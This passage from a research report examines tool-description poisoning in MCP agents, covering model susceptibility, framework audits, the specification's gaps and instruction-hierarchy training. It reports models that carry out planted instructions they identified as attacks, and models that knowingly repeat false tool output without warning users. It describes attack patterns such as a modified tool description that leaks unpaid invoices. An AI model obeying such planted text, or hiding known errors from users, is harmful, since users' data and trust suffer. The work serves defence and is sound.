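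If models trusted false claims mainly because they lacked evidence, they should reject a false claim when they already know the truth. Yang and colleagues tested this using tool results. They gave 14 models three tools, for web search, document summaries and calculations, and replaced the relevant part of each result with something plausible but wrong. They recorded how often the models repeated the error, both overall and on questions the models had answered correctly without the tool.

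| Tool | Repeated the error, all questions | Repeated the error despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Prior knowledge helped models resist false search results, but far less than it should have. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several gave a different answer when given altered search results. Even when the search results made absurd claims, such as that the German chancellor was the number 11, models repeated the error in 12.6% of cases.

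Many of the models had noticed the problem but did not act on it. In the calculation task, two Qwen models that reason before answering mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they went on to give the wrong number. In most of those runs, their reasoning also contained the right number. Across the search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated an error included a warning to the user. Claude Sonnet 5 similarly carried out planted instructions that it had identified as attacks.

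The source of a claim can matter more than its content. Six models repeated a wrong calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. Yang and colleagues caution that the models' access to tools also changed between these conditions, and the source made hardly any difference for search results. Still, a lack of evidence alone does not explain why a model accepts a wrong sum from a calculator when it can reject the same sum from a person.

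Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test on leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These models repeated plausible errors about half the time, and did so on 33% to 40% of the questions they could answer without searching. Yet Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 almost never followed planted instructions in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a model can learn to refuse instructions from a tool while still accepting the information it provides. If this extends to documentation, models that resist tool poisoning may still be easy to mislead with an ordinary false description. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because they falsified only results.

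Models can sometimes discount a source when they have information about it. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated actors received the same false statement and only the declared level of trust in its source varied. Actors told to trust the source took roughly nine hundred futile actions per run because of the falsehood, while those told to distrust it took none. This is causal evidence, but only for one class of model in one simulated world. The effect was much weaker when Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to search results. Models repeated errors in 70.3% of cases when results were labeled low-reliability and 74.9% when they were labeled high-reliability.

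An agent can also gather its own evidence about a tool. In *PLAY2PROMPT*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a program try out each tool and use the results to correct the documentation and write examples. Both open and commercial models then used the tools better. A trial call can't reveal everything a tool does, such as secretly copying the user's file, but agents usually lack evidence partly because of how developers build them.

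### How to separate the explanations

Training is the most likely explanation for why models differ. Shaikh and Montaruli gave all 18 models identical system prompts and tool definitions. One model almost never complied and another complied half the time, even though the position and form of the descriptions and the lack of independent evidence were the same for both. But models also differ in how they split text into tokens and handle long inputs, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not examine what happened inside them.

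Training probably also determines how the other factors affect a model. A role label has only the authority a model has learned to give it, which would explain why the same move from tool result to tool description made GPT-4.1 less vulnerable and GPT-5.4 more vulnerable. Developers have a reason to train models to follow documentation because it is useful. A lack of evidence explains why a model would believe an untested tool, but not why it would abandon an answer it knows to be right.

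A better experiment would start with one harmless instruction in a tool's description, such as a request to write an extra line to a log, and change one thing at a time. It would record whether the model followed the instruction and, separately, whether it believed the description's claims about the tool. Each explanation predicts that a different change will have a large effect.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce compliance |
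|---|---|
| Usefulness | Give the instruction no connection with using the tool |
| Training | Train a copy of the model on data with some false descriptions |
| Position | Move the same words from the system prompt to the description, then to a tool's result |
| Form | Keep the request but place it in text that does not look like documentation |
| Missing evidence | First show the model a result that contradicts the description |

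The experimenters would have to keep the planted text the same distance from the end of the input in every position, or they would confuse authority with recency. They would also have to make sure the model read it each time.

The training explanation would take the most work to test. Researchers would need to train several copies of an open model on the same tasks, with a different share of false tool descriptions for each copy (for example, none, an eighth or half). If the copies trained on false descriptions became more careful about claims but still followed planted instructions, the two problems would need separate remedies. The copies would also have to keep using accurately described tools well, since a model could resist every false claim and planted instruction by ignoring all descriptions.

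## Why does nothing in the agent loop check the documentation?

In most setups, nobody reviews a tool's description when its author publishes it, when a user installs the server, when the framework loads the text, before each call, or when the text changes. The people who maintain the registries, the frameworks and the protocol generally leave that review to users and operators, who may never see the text that the model reads.

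| Point | Who could review | What they can see | What normally happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Registry staff | The publisher's identity, and the code if it is public | The registry verifies the identity |
| Installation | User or operator | The server's name, its README and perhaps its code | Installing the server counts as approving its tools |
| Loading | Framework developers, through automatic checks | Every description in full, but no code | The framework copies the text into the model's input |
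| Each call | User | The tool's name and perhaps the arguments | The client may ask for approval |
| Later change | Framework developers or the operator | Old and new text, if their software kept the old | The new text replaces the old |

### Publication and installation

The official MCP Registry verifies who publishes a server. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each server's name contains a GitHub account or an internet domain, and only the owner of that account or domain can publish under that name. This stops a stranger from posing as a well-known company, but a verified publisher can still write a false description.

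The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to others, including package registries such as npm and PyPI, which distribute the code. The security company Socket quotes Antanavicius, a maintainer of the MCP Registry, as saying that the project would not host source code and would put off "tool poisoning countermeasures" until after its first version. Package registries are a poor substitute because a scanner that looks for malicious code can miss a sentence planted in a tool description, and users of a remote server may not download a package at all.

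According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, agents' host applications should use other registries, such as marketplaces built on the official registry, instead of using the official one directly. These other registries could add their own checks. Stacklok, a company with a commercial interest in the idea, proposes that curated registries inspect each server's source code to confirm, for example, that a tool marked as read-only writes nothing. The registry would then have evidence that the agent lacks, but only about the version it inspected.

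Installation is the only step where a person nearly always makes a decision. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note in their March 2026 post on annotations that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. One decision therefore covers every tool on the server. The servers in Shi and colleagues' sample averaged nearly nine tools each, so a careful user who connected five of them would have over forty descriptions to read.

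Agents that work inside a web browser may have no installation step. Google's Chrome team is publicly testing WebMCP, a related system that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. In guidance for agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that these tools' names, parameters and descriptions may contain hidden instructions, and that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. It recommends scanning descriptions before the agent runs any tool, restricting which sites the agent can reach, and having a second model compare each planned call with the user's request. The guidance gives no test results for these measures.

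In a companion guide for websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) advises tool authors to keep each description under 500 characters to avoid running into agents' safeguards. It also advises them to label tools with serious or irreversible effects, so the warning depends on the author's honesty.

### Loading the text: the framework audit

The framework handles every description just before the model reads it, so it is an obvious place for a check. Shaikh and Montaruli traced descriptions through the code of eleven frameworks, from the server's reply to the model's input, and found no deliberate defence in any of them. The twelfth configuration, OpenAI's plain interface, has no framework code to inspect.

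None of the frameworks checks tool descriptions for embedded commands, web addresses, encoded text or unusual length. None offers developers a length limit or a list of approved descriptions, or compares a new tool list with the previous one.

Some of the frameworks have safety features that a developer could mistake for protection against poisoned descriptions. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call before running it, but it doesn't inspect the description that led to the call. The sandbox in smolagents limits the damage that generated code can do, but the poisoned text still reaches the model. Pydantic AI validates the structure of a tool's schema, but a poisoned description passes because it is valid text.

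The audit covered frameworks with more than 500,000 downloads a month, out of roughly fifty that support MCP. It did not cover finished products such as Cursor or Microsoft's Copilot Studio, whose makers may add their own checks.

The results of the July 2026 attack tests are consistent with the audit. Each row of the table pools the valid runs across all models and scenarios.

| Framework | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Success rate |
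|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 37 | 810 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 123 | 742 | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 189 | 808 | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 189 | 806 | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 172 | 726 | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 195 | 810 | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 192 | 792 | 24.2% |
| DSPy | 190 | 754 | 25.2% |
| OpenAI API (no framework) | 200 | 792 | 25.3% |
| Agno | 190 | 742 | 25.6% |
| CrewAI | 179 | 685 | 26.1% |
| smolagents | 257 | 748 | 34.4% |

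Attacks succeeded about as often with no framework as with eight of the frameworks. A chi-squared test found no significant difference among these nine setups (p = 0.91). If all nine had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 91% of the time. The test assumes independent runs, but these runs shared models and scenarios, so Shaikh and Montaruli use the result only to describe how similar the rates are.

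Frameworks with similar averages can still differ for a particular model. With Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks, so an operator who uses that model could gain or lose a lot by changing framework.

The set-up may also have made the frameworks look more alike than they are. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. The connectors for LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, LlamaIndex and smolagents would have failed or dropped one of the two tools, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. This is a sensible way to test how a description affects a model that reads it, but it removed any accidental protection that the name clash would have given in those five frameworks.

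Pydantic AI's lower rate comes from the same name clashes. It refuses to register two tools with the same name, so runs with a clash stopped before the model saw anything, and the researchers counted 250 such runs as resistant. Without those runs, attacks succeeded in 123 of 492 cases, or 25%, close to the usual rate.

An attacker can get around Pydantic AI's rule against duplicate tool names by choosing another name. The rule also blocks two legitimate servers that both offer `read_file`. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients resolve such clashes, for example by adding a prefix for each server, but that would let the malicious tool in under its prefixed name.

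AG2 had the lowest rate because the component that executes its calls rarely completed one that sent data out, although the models still wrote the malicious calls. In 24 of AG2's 37 successful attacks, the agent only read the planted file, and the attacker's web server never received a request. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework, because the same calls would go through if they were executed another way. AG2 may also block legitimate calls, but these tests would not have shown it.

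### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol specification has rules against trusting some of the information servers provide, but the strictest one doesn't cover tool descriptions. In the specification, words such as "must" and "should" have a formal meaning only when capitalised. MUST marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may have reasons not to follow.

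| Subject | Wording | Formal force |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Clients "MUST" treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Requirement |
| Descriptions of a tool's behaviour | "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server" | Principle, in lower case |
| Consent | "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" | Principle, in lower case |
| A person able to refuse calls | There "SHOULD" always be one | Recommendation |
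| The arguments of a call | Clients "SHOULD" show them to the user first | Recommendation |

The two principles come from the opening page of the Model Context Protocol specification, which also says that the protocol cannot enforce them. The November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), contains the same sentences, so this was the stated policy well before the July 2026 attack tests.

The tools page only recommends confirmation prompts, so a compliant agent need not ask before every call, despite the consent principle. The formal requirement on trust covers annotations, which are mostly yes-or-no hints, but not the paragraph of prose that the model follows. Even for annotations, each client decides which servers to trust.

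The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and it requires clients to distrust annotations. Mohiuddin therefore goes too far in claiming, in an Internet-Draft (a working document for internet standards), that it has no normative security requirements. Shaikh and Montaruli seem right in their narrower complaint that it has no mandatory rules for handling descriptions.

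### Why one approval does not cover later changes

A client that treats installation as approval has approved a server, not a particular text. The server sends its tool list again later, and the client recognises the server and accepts whatever descriptions it now supplies. To notice a change, the client would have to store more than a name:

```
usual record:   server, tool name
fuller record:  server, tool name, hash of description and schema
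```

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if anyone edits even one character. With the fuller record, software could stop and require new approval whenever the hash changed. This check would not detect new code if the description stayed the same.

Microsoft's guidance to customers describes how an attacker could exploit an approval that covers only the server. (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* dates the guidance to 30 June 2026.) In Microsoft's example, a finance team builds an agent to handle suppliers' invoices and connects it to the company's supplier list, email, and an outside server that validates bank details. A manager approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

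Later, a developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description now contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each validation request. The description presents this as a requirement for detecting fraud. If the company's settings don't require a new approval, the new description takes effect immediately. An analyst then asks an ordinary question about a supplier and gets a plausible answer, while the server passes the invoice summary to the attacker.

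Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern, not a specific incident. It reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but names no victims and gives no figures. It also recommends its own security products throughout, but the weakness in the example doesn't depend on them, because any client that remembers only which server it approved would accept the altered description.

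The specification has no rule that would have stopped the change. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences in the July 2026 revision, including a new field that tells clients how long they may reuse a tool list. The field helps a client keep its copy current but doesn't show whether anyone has reviewed the new text. None of the listed changes calls for renewed approval.

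The new revision forbids servers from varying their tool lists between connections, which should make it harder to show a reviewer one list and a customer another. But a dishonest operator can ignore the rule, and the list may still vary with the caller's permissions, so a reviewer whose permissions differ from the analyst's might approve a list that the analyst's agent never receives.

Operators who want to catch changes can put a separate program between their agents and the servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for example, specifies a gateway that compares tool schemas with a stored baseline and grades changes by severity. None of the audited frameworks makes this comparison, so operators have to know that they need a separate program.

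### Why approving a call does not reveal its cause

A confirmation dialog shows what the agent is about to do. To recognise a manipulated call, the user would also need to know what the agent would have done without the planted instruction, and the dialog can't show her that.

Sometimes she can work it out. For example, she may stop an email if she reads the address and doesn't recognize it. This is why the specification's advice to show arguments is useful. Cursor's dialog in the 2025 demonstration might have exposed the theft if it hadn't hidden most of the text. The invoice case is harder because the analyst would see a call to an approved server with some extra financial data attached. She would have to know that validating bank details doesn't require a summary of unpaid invoices, even though the tool's description now lists one as required.

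Microsoft points out that each of the agent's actions looks legitimate. The analyst's company has approved the tool, the database query uses the analyst's permissions, and the outgoing call goes to an approved server. A monitor that checks one action at a time could pass all of them.

Asking users to approve tool calls works even less well when a tool's description is false or promotional. Before a tool converts a PDF, the approval dialog may show the names of the tool and the file, but not that the code will upload the file. If the agent chose a tool because its description praised it, the dialog shows that tool but not the better one the agent passed over.

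An author can also influence whether a dialog appears. The MCP maintainers say that a client might, for example, skip the confirmation for a tool marked as read-only, but only if it comes from a trusted server. Chrome's less strict guidance tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something "unless the tool description or annotations" clearly state otherwise. A dishonest author could exploit this by writing that the tool changes nothing, so developers should apply MCP's trusted-server rule here as well.

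Many agents also run with no one available to approve their calls. The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Sandboxing can limit what a malicious program does to the computer, but the invoice theft used only tools and connections that the company had deliberately allowed.

### Five reports, five rejections

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations. All five were rejected, for reasons that deserve a fair hearing.

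| Project | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's software development kit | Descriptions that change after approval | Hosts should review tool calls, since an attacker would control any notification of a change |
| LangChain | Authenticity of the data it passes on | The library is meant to pass on information exactly as the server supplies it |
| LangChain | Calls to MCP tools that skip validation against the schema | The software works as intended |
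| AutoGen (Microsoft) | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
| Haystack (deepset) | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

A host can notice a change by comparing the tool list it receives today with the one it saved yesterday. The kit's maintainers are right that an attacker won't announce a malicious change, but this comparison doesn't depend on an announcement. They suggest reviewing calls instead, which doesn't show the user the text that caused the call.

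LangChain's position is a reasonable objection to filtering. A library that silently rewrote documentation would be hard for developers to work with, and legitimate descriptions often contain commands and mention other tools. But the objection is much weaker against a program that only compares a description with a saved copy and reports any differences.

Microsoft's reply works better for a local server than for a remote one. A local server's program may already run with the same privileges as the client, so an attacker who controls it has little need to trick the model. The remote server in the invoice example had no access to the company's unpaid invoices until the agent followed the server's description and fetched them. The company had trusted the server to validate bank details, which is a much narrower permission than reading the accounts.

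There is some tension between this reply and Microsoft's guidance of June 2026, which tells customers to treat tool descriptions like the operator's standing instructions and to review changes to them on critical agents. The two are compatible if "trusted" means that the operator has done that review. But a framework that assumes the review has taken place can't tell when it hasn't. (The report concerned AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 framework in the attack tests.)

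Shaikh and Montaruli argue that the replies together leave nobody responsible. The people behind each layer point to another layer, and the remaining defence is the model's own training. They add that no model provider guarantees resistance to planted instructions by contract, and that any update could change a model's behaviour. They blame the lack of any commercial or legal incentive, though they did not study incentives. Five reports are also a small sample, and the researchers have published only a selection from the replies. One of the four organisations, deepset, did promise to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

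The same dispute has started over browser tools. W3C's slide presentation *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* lists as an open question which responsibilities belong to WebMCP's design and which belong to the agents.

### Who should do the reviewing?

The best argument for leaving review to operators is that they know what each agent is for. The MCP maintainers note that the risk of an email search tool depends on which other tools the agent has. The people running a registry can't know that a company will connect a bank-details server to an agent that can also read its invoices, but the company knows this and can withhold the invoices or require approval before the agent sends out any financial data.

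Operators often can't check whether a tool's description is true, because they can't see the code. Where they can see it, every operator would have to repeat the same inspection. A curated registry could inspect each version once for everyone, provided that the tool's author shares the source code. Even then, the registry can't easily confirm that a remote server is running the code it inspected.

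Frameworks are the natural place to detect changes. In all twelve tested configurations, the software requested the tool list at most once per session, so comparing fingerprints would take almost no time. One update would also protect every application built on the framework. Deciding whether unfamiliar text is malicious is much harder. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built caught fewer than half of their attack scenarios, so a framework that offered only such a scanner might give its users false confidence.

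The case for building at least change detection into frameworks therefore seems stronger than the vendors' replies suggest. A framework would only have to store what someone approved and compare it with the current version, without deciding whom to trust. New labels in the protocol would not serve the same purpose, because a server's author writes them too. The interest group reviewing proposals for such labels can only make recommendations, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

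A warning about a changed tool description is useful only if someone can judge the change. A company with a security team could compare the two versions and ask the author why a bank-details tool now needs unpaid invoices. A person at home would probably click "approve", and would benefit more from a registry that held back new versions until someone had inspected them.

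## Can models be trained to weigh instructions by their source?

When nobody reviews a tool's description, the model's own judgement is the last defence. AI companies try to improve that judgement by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of text sources that determines which instructions prevail when they conflict. This training has made models much better at ignoring instructions hidden in web pages and other tool results.

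Tool descriptions are a harder case. OpenAI's researchers place them at the top of the hierarchy, alongside the operator's instructions. A poisoned description may also add a step that the user never thought to forbid, so that it conflicts with no other instruction.

### The original hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking instructions by source instead. The system message comes first, because only the application's developer can write it. The user's messages come second, the model's own earlier output third, and tool results last.

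A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is "aligned" with the higher-ranked ones, meaning that it shares their goals and rules. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should agree to speak Spanish when a user asks, but not to become a gardening assistant. Wallace and colleagues also count an instruction as misaligned if it is merely unrelated to the developer's purpose, such as asking the car sales chatbot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can, and refuse if it can't proceed otherwise.

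The researchers generated training examples in opposite ways for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they used "context synthesis". A language model wrote a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. The researchers put the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they used "context ignorance", which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

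In some tasks, such as translation, the model should never follow instructions in the text. If the text contains a command, the model should translate the command. To get correct answers for these tasks, the researchers added a warning not to follow instructions in the text and discarded the answers in which the model followed them anyway. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning, so that it would behave as if the warning were always there.

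For web browsing, Wallace and colleagues trained a second model to write instructions into search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the planted text. They treated every instruction in a tool result as misaligned, which they acknowledged was a simplification. They also left out examples from other tools to test whether the training would carry over to them.

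Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on these hierarchy examples improved its robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, compared with a version that had similar training without them. Robustness also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the training had left out, including instructions in the results of other tools. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, worked much less well.

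The trained model followed most harmless instructions nearly as often as the comparison model. It did worse on two tests designed to be difficult, one with innocent questions about its system message and one with harmless requests that looked like attempts to break its safety rules.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

OpenAI has since added a level for developers between the system message and the user, and has changed the training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and receives a reward for good ones. The tasks are meant to avoid three problems: a model may fail a task because it is hard, not because the model misjudged the hierarchy; a second model grading the responses may be easy to fool; and a model can earn rewards by refusing everything.

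Their tasks are therefore very simple. A system message might require the word "kiwi" in every response, or forbid revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the model being trained complied. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make that model break the rule, tests it, and revises it based on the result. The attacker always practises on the latest version of the model, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Other tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message marks as not confidential, and refusing them counts as a failure.

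The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on these tasks.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's own test of planted instructions | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests from IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests from TensorTrust, a public data set | 91% | 90% |
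| Chat responses that won against those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The improvement on harmless IH-Challenge requests is unsurprising, since the model was trained on similar ones. The TensorTrust result is better evidence that it had not simply learned to refuse. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise refusal, the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, but average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%, so a comparison based on robustness alone would have favoured the worse model.

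Tests with a fixed set of attacks can overstate a model's robustness, because real attackers change their wording until something works. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the model on IH-Challenge tasks and revise their attempts as they went. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. Adding a second copy of the model to check each response for violations reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

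Other researchers have focused on the training data. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) prompts the model to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before it answers, and then rewards answers that a program can verify. Guo and colleagues object that a similar approach uses harder tasks and fixed attacks, and is more likely to produce needless refusals. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts with two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each, to produce one response that follows the right instruction and one that follows the wrong one.

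### Training on preferences

Pairs like these suit a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example has a prompt that contains a conflict, a preferred response that follows the higher-ranked instruction, and a rejected response that follows the lower-ranked one. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training:

```
margin = log[ P(preferred) / P₀(preferred) ] − log[ P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ]

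loss   = −log σ(β × margin)
```

P is the probability the model currently gives a response, and P₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the margin. The margin starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, which lowers the loss.

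Standard DPO treats every violation as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weight violations by the ranks of the two sources. They use five levels:

| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model provider's fixed rules |
| 1 | The developer's system prompt |
| 2 | Settings for the individual user, such as language or permissions |
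| 3 | The user's messages |
| 4 | Data and tool outputs |

When an instruction at level j tries to override one at the higher-ranked level i, the new loss subtracts an offset δ:

```
loss = −log σ(β × margin − δ)

δ = α × (j − i) × (4 − i)
```

The first bracket is the gap between the levels. The second is the number of levels below the one under attack, so an attack on the provider's rules counts more than an attack on the user. Bolliger and Jäger also tried a linear version without the second bracket.

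Suppose the margin for some pair has reached 5, which means that training has multiplied the likelihood of the preferred response, relative to the rejected one, by about 148. The table below shows how the loss then depends on the conflict, using the paper's values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The last column gives the strength of the push towards a larger margin, from 0 to 1.

| Conflict | δ | Loss | Push |
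|---|---|---|---|
| Any conflict, standard DPO | 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Tool output against the user | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Tool output against the developer | 2.7 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Tool output against the provider's rules | 4.8 | 4.31 | 0.99 |

At this point standard DPO's gradient is already small, while the weighted version's is still large for the most serious conflicts. In theory, the offset sets a target margin of δ/β, which is 48 in the last row. Bolliger and Jäger report that well-trained models typically reach margins of one to five and call targets above ten aspirational, so in practice the offset mostly keeps the gradient large.

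The formula gives its smallest offset to a conflict between a tool's output and the user. Bolliger and Jäger argue that overriding the provider's rules is structurally more dangerous than overriding a user's request. That may be true for a chatbot, but in many attacks on agents, the tool's output works against the user.

### What the weighting achieved

Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 8,700 pairs covering all ten combinations of levels. They included 2,000 harmless requests with suspicious words, such as "Forget about the history and just explain what Python is", and set the offset for these to zero. They also marked the level of each piece of text with special tokens and a signal inside the network.

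| Training | Resolved conflicts correctly | Put the user above tool output | Resolved conflicts in unmarked text | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 20.8% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 73.6% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Linear weighting | 71.9% | 66.0% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Full weighting | 83.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% | 5.7% |

The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% overstates the benefit of training. The untrained model had never seen the level markers and returned an empty response to about half the prompts with conflicts. When the conflicts appeared as ordinary text without the markers, the untrained model resolved 66.0% and the fully weighted one 79.3%.

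The advantage over standard DPO on conflicts is also small, at about eleven of the 458 test cases, and the researchers trained each version only once, so chance could explain it. There was no advantage on conflicts between the user and tool output, where the offset is smallest. The fall in needless refusals from 12.0% to 5.7%, measured on nearly a thousand prompts, is more convincing.

Even so, the model became much more reluctant to answer prompts unlike its training data. XSTest, a public test, includes 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The untrained model fully answered 80.6% of them, compared with 41.2% after standard DPO and 55.6% with full weighting.

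### Three levels or five?

To test whether the extra levels helped, Bolliger and Jäger merged the top three into a single system level and trained another copy. Both versions in this comparison used the linear weighting.

| Test | Five levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved conflicts correctly, marked text | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Resolved conflicts correctly, unmarked text | 84.3% | 78.0% |
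| Put the user above tool output, marked text | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Put the developer above user settings, marked text | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Put the developer above user settings, unmarked text | 76.7% | 56.7% |
| Refused harmless requests in the researchers' own test | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Fully answered harmless XSTest questions | 53.5% | 83.1% |
| Obeyed a stray instruction in data (SEP, a public test) | 13.9% | 47.2% |

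Bolliger and Jäger conclude that neither five levels nor three is better overall. They argue that models trained with five levels learn a more general ability that still works without the markers, while models trained with three learn a narrower skill of telling the system, the user and tools apart.

Their main example of the narrower skill is the conflict between a developer's instructions and a user's settings, where they say the three-level model collapsed. Only the results on unmarked text support this reading. With markers, the five-level model did slightly worse than the three-level model on that conflict.

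The 88.7% result gives an operator worried about tools a reason to prefer three levels, but the SEP result favors fewer. In the SEP test, the researchers put the real task in the developer's prompt and a text containing a stray question in the user's message. The three-level model answered the stray question more than three times as often. The results therefore don't show that more levels are always better, or that fewer are enough. The researchers also didn't try three levels with the full weighting.

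Bolliger and Jäger deliberately excluded models that take actions, which is a more serious limitation for agents. A model that gives the right written response when a document contains a stray command might still open a private file when a tool's description presents this as a requirement.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent evaluations from 2025 are less encouraging than the developers' own figures. Bolliger and Jäger summarise two of them. Zhang and colleagues found that open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. Geng and colleagues found that a claim of authority, such as professional expertise, could override the instruction hierarchy in deployed models. Poisoned tool descriptions often claim authority too.

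Few of these evaluations test tool descriptions separately from tool results. In Sakib and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 resisted instructions planted in results but often followed those planted in descriptions, so a model that handles one level of an instruction hierarchy correctly may not do so for text that arrives elsewhere.

### Where does a tool description rank?

Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy includes the list of available tools in the system message, so the list has the highest privilege, while the results of those tools have the lowest. IH-Challenge keeps this arrangement and lists tool definitions as part of the system message. Bolliger and Jäger put the data that tools return at their lowest level and give tool descriptions no level of their own.

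This was a reasonable choice in April 2024, when an application's developer would typically have written its list of tools. Anthropic released MCP seven months later, and now a stranger may write part of that list. The hierarchy ranks text by the message that contains it, so the stranger's words can gain the operator's authority.

Taken literally, the hierarchy then gives the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Anna, but a calculator's description in the system message says all email must go to an attacker's address. Because the system message outranks the user, a model that had learned the hierarchy perfectly would send Anna's email to the attacker. GPT-5.4's results would fit this behavior, but GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, so the hierarchy is at most part of the explanation.

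OpenAI's public rules for its models, the Model Spec, include a principle that could prevent this. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the first edition (2024), which ranked the platform highest, followed by the developer, the user and then tools. That edition also classed tool outputs and any quoted text in messages, including JSON, as untrusted data. The model had to treat instructions in them as "information rather than instructions".

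Tool definitions often reach a model as JSON, so a strict reader could conclude that a tool description has no authority of its own, even inside the system message. But OpenAI probably did not have tool definitions in mind, because the developer who supplies them normally wants the model to use them.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order of authority in the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey developers and users except in particular categories of harmful request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that every instruction gets an authority level, and named OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. An outside tool author is none of these, though their text may arrive in a developer's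 message. Bolliger and Jäger describe Anthropic's usage policy and constitutional principles as a similar stack of tiers.

Giving tool descriptions their own rank, below user instructions, would fix the email example because the user's choice of recipient would prevail, but it would not stop attacks that add a step without contradicting any other instruction.

### Priority and scope

The difficulty is easiest to see in the formal rule behind IH-Challenge. The model begins with every possible response and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. Each source narrows the choice to the responses that satisfy its instructions, C(i). If that would leave no response at all, the model ignores the source:

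```
allowed(i) = allowed(i−1) ∩ C(i)    if any response remains
allowed(i) = allowed(i−1)           otherwise
```

Suppose a user asks for the time, and the clock tool's description contains an instruction to open a private file first. The two instructions don't conflict, because the model can open the file and then give the time. The ranking applies only when instructions conflict, so a model that follows the rule will do both, even if descriptions have the lowest rank.

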